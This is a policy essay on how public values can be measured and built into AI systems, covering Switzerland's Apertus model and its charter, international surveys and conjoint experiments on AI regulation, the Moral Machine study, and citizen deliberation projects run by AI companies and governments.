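Suppose a model agrees with a statement about immigration 70% of the time when "agree" is the first option and 40% of the time when it is the second. A tester who used only one order would report that the model leans toward agreeing or disagreeing, depending on the order chosen. Asking the question another 1,000 times in the same order wouldn't help, because repetition reduces only random error, and this error comes from the order. The tester has to vary the order and report both the average, 55%, and the gap of 30 points.

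People are inconsistent as well. For *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026), researchers asked American adults to choose between pairs of values for AI, such as safety and honesty. Everyone saw each of ten pairs twice, with the order reversed the second time. The 1,649 people in the final sample made the same choice both times for 79% of the pairs on average. Choosing at random would produce 50%. If people had firm views on some pairs and chose at random on the rest, the firm views would cover about 59% of the pairs.

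The respondents also took nine seconds longer over the pairs on which they switched, which suggests that they found the two values about equally important. A model that switches occasionally may therefore be no less consistent than the voters it is supposed to represent. But if it switches on half the pairs, its answers contain no more information than coin flips.

Tests that allow only "agree" or "disagree" create a separate problem. A chatbot that would normally set out both sides of a dispute has to pick one, and its pick may have little to do with the answers users see. The best response is to ask open-ended questions of the kind users ask, in many wordings, and to repeat each one. Bisconti and Galisai propose a similar approach for European standards. They would call a test reproducible if the property it measures stays stable under controlled changes, for instance to the prompt, even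 when the model's exact words differ. They would also have providers list the functions they haven't tested.

This makes the results more reliable, but someone has to grade written answers instead of counting ticked boxes, and graders disagree. When the developers of the Swiss model Apertus asked volunteers which prompts were ideologically controversial, the volunteers were unanimous on only 52% of them. People will probably find it even harder to agree on whether an answer is slanted.

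### Switzerland's Apertus and its charter

Apertus is an attempt to build a national set of values into a model and publish how this was done. The Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich developed it with the national supercomputing centre. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes the process in unusual detail, and the team released the model's weights, its code and the means to reconstruct its training data.

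That openness makes some legal tests much better. The developers left out websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, and outsiders can check this. To test whether the model memorises its sources, the developers planted passages from old books in the training data, some of them 128 times, then asked the model to continue them. Its continuations were generally no closer to the originals than its continuations of books outside the training data. It reproduced only 22 of 10,672 passages largely intact, all from works such as Shakespeare's plays and the Bible, which also appear repeatedly elsewhere in the data. COMPL-AI's testers could do nothing comparable because they had to guess what data other companies' models were trained on.

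Testing for values was harder. The team wrote a Swiss AI Charter of 11 articles, based on what it saw as Switzerland's constitutional values, including neutrality, consensus-building and respect for cultural diversity. The articles' topics include preventing harm, openly handling conflicts between values, supporting collective decisions and keeping humans in control.

The team then asked 163 Swiss residents how far chatbots should follow each article. On average, about 91% of the answers were "always" or "usually", 6% were neutral or unsure, and 3% were against. Hernández-Cano and colleagues conclude that the charter captures shared Swiss values.

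That is too generous, because people in any country would probably want clear, accurate and useful answers. Approval is that high partly because the charter avoids what people argue about. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), an earlier project that drew up a model's principles from public suggestions, shows how this happens. Some participants wanted AI to put the common good before individual rights, and others wanted the opposite. The researchers left out both suggestions because the opinion groups didn't agree on them. The Swiss charter has an article on conflicts between values, but residents ranked it among the less important articles.

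Training the charter into the model took several steps:

1. Qwen3-32B, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, sorted the training prompts into controversial and uncontroversial ones. The version of this method that the team tested against people's labels was right 73% of the time. The final set had 72,698 controversial prompts.
2. Apertus and five other models wrote answers to the controversial prompts.
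3. Qwen3-32B read the charter and rated each answer from 1 to 9 for how well it followed it. If it gave a 60% probability to a 7 and 40% to an 8, the answer scored 7.4. It then compared the five best answers in pairs.
4. The team trained Apertus to favour answers that ranked high against ten of its own earlier ones. An answer that scored at least as well as eight of the ten earned a reward of 0.8.

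The recommended instructions for running Apertus as a chatbot also include a summary of the charter.

So a Chinese company's model interpreted Swiss values each time it rated an answer. That needn't have distorted the result, since the judge was given the charter, but the team's check couldn't have detected such a distortion. The developers had Qwen3-32B make a good answer worse in several steps, then tested whether the judge's ratings fell accordingly. This shows that the judge can recognise a bad answer, but not that it would agree with people in Zurich or Geneva about neutrality. The team could have tested that agreement by asking some of its survey respondents to rate a few hundred answers.

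The standard safety tests cover other things, such as bias, toxic language and help with crime, so they don't fill this gap. On HarmBench, which measures how often a model goes along with harmful requests, the larger Apertus model did so in 32% of cases, more often than most fully open models but less often than some popular ones, such as Google's Gemma 3. The team had decided against training the model to resist deliberate manipulation, because anyone who downloads an open model can train its safeguards away.

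For the same reason, nobody can hold users of Apertus to the charter, which also isn't law. Neither parliament nor the voters adopted it, and a Swiss company can use a different model without violating it. The Swiss AI Initiative, which is behind the project, plans to open the charter to wider participation.

The charter's publication would be an advantage if parliament ever wanted to make it binding, because a critic could point to the numbered clause that an answer breaks. But parliament would still have to decide who rates the answers, and whether an answer that scores 6 out of 9 for neutrality is neutral enough.

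## What the public wants: surveys, experiments and citizen deliberation

The Swiss residents who endorsed the Apertus charter didn't have to give anything up to endorse it. Many surveys about AI law share this weakness, because people can ask for safety, innovation, privacy and speed all at once. Legislators also need to know what people would choose when these goals conflict, and whether they would keep to that choice after hearing the arguments against it.

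### Support for rules that few people have heard of

One of the largest surveys, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), collected answers online from 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, helped fund the study, but the university team ran it independently. Each respondent answered questions about one randomly chosen subject: generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI in hiring and promotion, or AI in general.

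*Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), the full report from the University of Melbourne and KPMG, reports that 70% of respondents agreed that AI needs regulation, ranging from 48% in India to 86% in Finland. In the 17 countries that the team had also surveyed in 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, the figure stayed at 71%.

Only 43% of respondents thought the current rules and safeguards were adequate, while 38% thought they weren't. But 83% knew of no law, regulation or government policy on AI in their own country, so most of those who judged the rules can't have known what the rules were. Their answers probably express general confidence or unease, which is worth knowing, but legislators can't use them to decide which provisions to amend.

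Respondents could also support more than one form of regulation, and a majority supported each option. Support was 76% for international law, 71% for joint regulation by government and industry, 69% for the government or existing regulators, 65% for industry, and 64% for a new independent regulator. These figures offer little guidance to a government that can adopt only one of them.

In April 2025, a team including Natali Helberger asked 6,961 people in Brazil, Denmark, Japan, the Netherlands, South Africa and the United States to choose the three aspects of life that AI regulation should protect. According to AlgoSoc's *Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (2025), human rights came first in all six countries, followed overall by economic well-being and national security. Religious beliefs and local traditions came last overall, though people in Brazil,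 South Africa and the United States mentioned them more often. This is some evidence against building a national framework around tradition, but the team didn't survey Russia or China, where governments do so.

AlgoSoc concludes that citizens don't favour the recent push for deregulation, but the survey is stronger evidence that they oppose having no rules than that they oppose having fewer. Respondents rejected leaving technology companies free of government restrictions, and they wanted governments to decide when AI is safe. However, they also wanted only high-risk AI to be regulated, which many supporters of lighter rules could accept.

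People also care which government makes the rules. Pew Research Center (2025) reports that across 25 countries, a median of 37% trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively and 48% did not. Among Americans, 44% did and 47% did not. *How People Around the World View AI*, the study's overview, adds that more people trusted their own country and the EU than trusted the United States or China. If rules spread across borders, people abroad may object less to European ones than to American or Chinese ones.

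### What people choose when they can't have everything

In a conjoint experiment, people see pairs of invented options whose features vary at random, and choose the one they prefer from each pair. Researchers then compare how often people choose options with and without a given feature. The random variation averages out the other features, so any difference comes from the feature itself.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used this method with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The proposed regulations varied in whether they aimed to protect people's safety or strengthen innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote them, and whether they applied nationally or internationally. A respondent might have to choose between a national safety rule written by firms and an international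 innovation rule written by governments. Every respondent judged nine pairs of regulations, three each about AI in the workplace, policing and war.

People chose safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. This slightly understates the preference for safety, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of the pairs, and those pairs always count as an even split. In the other 57%, people must have chosen the safety proposal about 60% of the time (0.43 × 50% + 0.57 × 60.5% ≈ 56%), which is a clear majority but leaves two in five choices for innovation. The preferences for governments over firms and for international over national rules were only about a quarter as large.

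The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States. In China and India, it was not statistically significant after the researchers weighted the samples to match the population. Brazilians slightly preferred rules written by firms. Chinese respondents preferred national rules to international ones, while Americans had no clear preference between the two.

Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that several governments' priorities differ from their citizens' preferences, most of all those of the American government, whose emphasis on innovation doesn't match what Americans chose. This seems fair as a broad description but is less useful for drafting rules, because the proposals had no content beyond the three features. Someone who chose "people's safety against AI harms" over "technological innovation in AI" didn't learn which products would arrive later or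 what they would cost.

The Health Foundation, a British charity, asked about more specific trade-offs. Health Foundation's *Attitudes to technology and AI in health care* (2026) reports a survey of 8,000 members of the UK public, who said which of two things mattered more when the health service uses AI:

| First option | Chose it | Second option | Chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lot of evidence that AI tools work | 72% | AI tools are available quickly | 28% |
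| Strict rules and regulations | 71% | Encouraging companies to develop AI in the UK | 29% |
| A human checks the tool's outputs | 70% | People get test results as quickly as possible | 30% |
| Tools are as accurate as possible | 50% | We can explain why they produced their results | 50% |
| People get health advice as quickly as possible | 45% | People always get advice from a person | 55% |

The even split on accuracy and explanations matters because the AI Act and many other frameworks promise both. The split may depend on context. NatCen, a British research institute, found that people in Britain put explainability ahead of accuracy when asked about AI technologies more generally. An effect of context would fit Simion and Kelp's view that patients need less explanation than people refused credit. But the two surveys also worded their questions differently, so they can't show whether context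 or wording accounts for the different results.

The Health Foundation also tested the effect of human oversight in an experiment. It told half its sample that staff would check an AI system's decisions and the other half that they wouldn't. With checks, 50% were happy for AI to choose their medicine or treatment and 35% were not. Without checks, support fell markedly, most of all for diagnosis and treatment. Because people were assigned to the two groups at random, the difference must come from the checks rather than from one group being more nervous about AI.

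### Whether the people who build AI want the same things

Engineers often end up choosing metrics and thresholds, so it matters whether they share the public's priorities. For *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) asked three groups in the United States to choose the five most important of 12 values. After removing careless respondents, they had 516 members of the public, 607 online workers of the kind who label training data, and 140 AI practitioners.

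Among the public, 76% placed safety in their top five values, and more than 60% chose performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners chose safety and performance less often, and fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often. When asked about particular uses, they also rated most of the values as less important than the public did.

This complicates the usual worry that engineers will neglect fairness unless the law makes them care. A threshold set by these practitioners might well be fairer than one set by popular vote, but it would still reflect priorities that the public doesn't share. The evidence on practitioners is fairly weak, though, because most of them responded to an open call on Twitter and all answered before ChatGPT was released. A follow-up, *From Values to Frameworks* (2026), also notes that the survey revealed little about why people preferred one value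 to another.

When Jakesch and colleagues then presented conflicts between values, all three groups put safety above both autonomy and transparency, but the public split almost evenly between fairness and performance. Across the three groups, people favoured performance for medical diagnosis and film recommendations, and fairness for bank loans and advertising. A law that ranked fairness and performance the same way for every use of AI would therefore go against these people's preferences for some uses.

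The researchers described a fair system as one that treats everyone equally and works equally well for everyone, so even the people who chose fairness for loans didn't say which measure of fairness a lender should use.

### The Moral Machine and its three groups of countries

The best-known attempt to map moral preferences about AI is an online game from before the era of chatbots. In *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), players decided what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail. In one scenario, the car must either stay on course and kill three elderly people crossing on a red signal, or swerve and kill a man, a woman and a boy inside it. The researchers randomly varied nine features of the scenarios, such as the number of people, their ages and whether they were crossing legally. They collected 39.6 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

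The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to survive than old ones. The team then grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by how similar their answers were, which produced three clusters:

- The Western cluster includes North America and many European countries. As Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, summarise the results, its members had the strongest preference for saving the greater number.
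- The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and had a much weaker preference for sparing the young.
- The Southern cluster covers Central and South America and some places once under French leadership. It had stronger preferences for sparing the young, women and people who are physically fit.

These are mostly differences of degree, and the presentation of the data can exaggerate them. On the project's website, Japan scores 0.00 for sparing more lives and the United States 0.68. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) explains that the site scales each preference so that the weakest of 117 countries gets zero and the strongest gets one. Japan's zero therefore means that its preference was the weakest of the 117. A manufacturer who mistook it for no preference would program cars for Japan to ignore the number of people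 killed.

The results also clashed with official guidance in Germany, where an ethics commission had proposed in 2017 to prohibit any distinction by personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues warned that a government that gives children no special status will have to explain why, and will face a backlash when a car kills a child, but they didn't conclude that Germany should change its rule.

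### How much people in one country disagree

All these comparisons between countries make it tempting to speak of Indian values or German values. But people in the same country disagree with each other far more than national averages differ. Lundgren and Tallberg asked people how far they agreed that AI requires regulation, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Country | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
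| China | 5.59 | 1.00 |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | 1.47 |
| United States | 5.40 | 1.59 |
| Germany | 5.30 | 1.44 |
| Brazil | 5.28 | 1.66 |
| South Africa | 5.07 | 1.89 |
| India | 4.77 | 1.97 |

The standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around the average. The largest gap between two national averages is 0.82 points, less than the standard deviation within any of the seven countries. The variance of the seven averages is about 0.07, while the average variance within a country is about 2.57. Country therefore accounts for about 3% of the variation in the answers (0.07/(0.07 + 2.57)).

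That figure covers a single question, and careless answers probably increase the spread within countries. About 39% of the sample failed a test that required them to tick only "Radio" and "TikTok" in a list of news sources. Reversing the comparison would take a great deal of carelessness, though.

Other obvious groupings don't explain much either. In the American survey by Jakesch and colleagues, the scenario, the respondent's group, and traits including age, sex, race and politics together explained only 7% to 15% of the variation in how important people rated each value. For the conflicts between values, they explained 3% to 8%. Among the almost half a million Moral Machine players who described themselves in a questionnaire, none of the six characteristics the researchers examined, such as income or religiosity, reversed any of the nine preferences.

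Most citizens don't share one set of values, so a government can't settle whose values to encode by appealing to the nation's values. It still has to say what happens to the large number of people who disagree.

### Asking the public to write the rules

Surveys record what people think before anyone has challenged their views. Organisers of deliberative exercises give participants information and other people's views, then look for a position the group can support. Some exercises with AI companies fall in between, because participants voted or ranked answers without meeting.

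| Exercise | Who took part | How organisers combined their views | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Online votes on each other's statements | An experimental model, and later one principle for Claude |
| Taiwan's alignment assembly, 2024 | About 450 people, recruited by random text message | Small-group video discussions and questionnaires | An anti-fraud law passed four months later |
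| Belgium's citizens' panel on AI, 2024 | 60 people chosen by lot | Three weekends of discussion, then joint recommendations | Advice to politicians |
| OpenAI's collective alignment project, 2025 | More than 1,000 people in many countries | Rankings of possible answers, which OpenAI compared with its own rules | Some changes to those rules |
| UK workshops on AI in healthcare, 2026 | 78 people | Discussion, which researchers summarised | Evidence for a national commission |

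The American project used a method designed to protect minorities. Participants voted on more than 1,000 short statements about how a chatbot should behave, and software grouped participants who tended to vote alike, which produced two groups. A statement ranked highly only if both groups liked it, because its score was roughly the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other.

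Suppose one group has 800 members and the other 200. If 90% of the large group and 20% of the small one agree with a statement, it has 76% support overall but scores only 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. A statement that 70% of each group agrees with ranks higher, with a score of 0.49, despite having less support overall. But the method protects only minorities that vote differently on enough statements to form a group. If 30 disabled participants are spread across both groups, their objections barely affect the score.

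Anthropic trained one model on the public's principles and another on its own. The two lists shared roughly half their ideas. The models did about equally well on language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less social bias. The public's model remained a research model. Anthropic later added a principle on respecting disability rights to the list it used for Claude 3 and credited this project, though the company decided which idea to keep.

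OpenAI asked people to rank different answers to contentious requests and explain their choices. Where the rankings differed from the Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, the company considered changing the document. It adopted some changes and rejected others. For example, it decided against letting its models tailor political content to individuals because of the risk of mass persuasion. That decision was probably sensible, but it confirms that the participants were advisers and OpenAI kept the final say.

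Taiwan's assembly has the strongest claim to have changed a law. Fraudsters were running online advertisements with faked celebrities when the digital ministry asked participants how to deal with deception online. Participants favoured making platforms verify who pays for advertisements, and a law passed in July 2024 requires this. Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time, has credited the assembly. The legislature might have acted anyway, since fraud is unpopular with voters, but the assembly gave it evidence that ordinary people would accept this remedy.

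The Belgian panel had much less chance to influence policy. The government convened it during Belgium's presidency of the Council of the EU. Negotiators had agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, two months before the panel first met, so its members could only advise on what should come next.

The British workshops are more recent and had a clearer purpose. The UK's medicines regulator had set up a National Commission on how to regulate AI in healthcare, with the Health Foundation as its research partner. Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities* describes three workshops in York, Milton Keynes and Cardiff in March and April 2026. Participants gave accuracy the highest priority and generally expected an AI tool to be at least as good as the relevant clinician. They wanted stricter requirements for diagnosis than for administrative work, and valued speed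 only once accuracy and oversight were assured.

These answers are much more useful to a regulator than a poll showing that people want safety. "At least as good as the relevant clinician" is close to a threshold, because a tester can compare the software's error rate with that of doctors reading the same scans.

Thornton, Gardner and colleagues (2026) combined the workshops with polling in *The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care* and found that support for medical AI was conditional on strong safeguards. The commission published its own report on 10 September, according to the University of Cambridge's AI programme (ai@cam, 2026). The public therefore had a formal route to be heard by the commission, while the Belgian panel had no such route for the AI Act. It is not yet known whether the regulator will adopt the clinician standard.

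### From a preference to a law

Suppose a health minister reads that 70% of people think a human check matters more than quick results, and proposes a law requiring a doctor to check every scan that software reads. If a hospital's software reads 1,000 scans a week but its doctors can check only 800, the backlog grows by 200 a week. After ten weeks, a new patient waits two and a half weeks for a result.

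Respondents weren't asked about that wait, so none of them agreed to it. Some of the 70% might accept it, while others would rather have doctors check only the scans that the software flags as uncertain. The survey shows that people value human checks, but the minister still has to find out how much delay they would accept and whether a less demanding rule would satisfy them.

Critics of participation doubt that asking the public more questions would help, because most people know little about the subject. The survey in which 83% of respondents knew of no AI rules supports them. Defenders can answer that people don't need to know the law to know what they want protection from, and that an assembly can teach them the rest. *Bridging public trust in AI* (Scott, 2025) also gives an example of what experts miss without the public. New York City launched a chatbot without enough testing or user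 involvement, and it gave wrong legal advice and worked badly for people who didn't speak English. Better testing alone might have caught the legal errors, but users would probably have noticed the language problem first.

Another objection is that people's answers depend on how researchers put the question. American adults, for example, switched between values for AI because the order of presentation had changed. Savulescu and colleagues acknowledge that mood and framing also affect people's answers to moral dilemmas. They reply that framing affects philosophers' intuitions too, so replacing the public with experts would risk "the tyranny of the unusual few". Researchers can at least vary the wording and give most weight to the preferences that stay the same.

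Unrepresentative samples are also a problem. Lundgren and Tallberg recruited so few Indians with little education that, after weighting, one respondent could count as much as 17 average ones. The Moral Machine's players were whoever chose to take part. Choosing people by lot helps, but only some of those invited will give up three weekends. The Health Foundation partly addressed this problem by telephoning 240 people at risk of digital exclusion, an approach other survey teams could copy.

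The most serious objection concerns minorities. In the 47-country survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, bias and environmental damage worried people least, though more than two-thirds still worried about each. If legislators ranked their duties by public concern, protection from discrimination would come near the bottom, possibly because most people don't expect to be the victims. National averages also hide differences between groups. In the survey by Jakesch and colleagues, Black respondents rated fairness as more important than white respondents did. Among Britons in the poorest of the Health Foundation's six social groups, 22% expected AI to improve care and 28% expected it to make care worse, whereas nationally more people expected improvement than decline.

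But legislators can't just guess what such groups want. Jakesch and colleagues found that people who had experienced discrimination did not put fairness ahead of performance more often than others, contrary to the researchers' expectations. That is a good reason to recruit extra members of the groups most at risk and report their answers separately, as well as to protect their rights whatever the majority prefers.

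Even a stable, well-informed and harmless preference may not show what the law should require, because people want different things as citizens and as customers. In earlier research by the Moral Machine team, which Savulescu and colleagues describe, 76% of respondents wanted self-driving cars to save the most lives, even if that meant sacrificing the passengers. But on a scale from 1 to 100, they rated their willingness to buy such a car at 19, compared with 50 for one that protected them and their families. They were also less likely to buy a self-driving car if the government required it to save the most lives. If self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, such a law could lead to more deaths by discouraging people from buying them.

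Savulescu and colleagues treat public attitudes as one input to ethical reasoning, in which policymakers compare people's judgments with ethical principles and revise either until the two are consistent. A widely shared preference counts as a reason for a policy unless it rests on prejudice. It should count for more where reasonable people disagree than where there is already an ethical consensus. On this view, a poll in favour of letting hiring software reject applicants because they are women should carry no weight, while one on how long patients would wait for a doctor's check should carry a lot.

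This gives policymakers wide discretion, and a minister could call any inconvenient preference a prejudice. A partial safeguard is to publish the participants' recommendations before the government responds, and require it to give a reason for each one it rejects. OpenAI did something similar when it explained which changes it had turned down. Unlike most ChatGPT users, who have no vote at OpenAI, voters can remove a minister whose reasons are poor.
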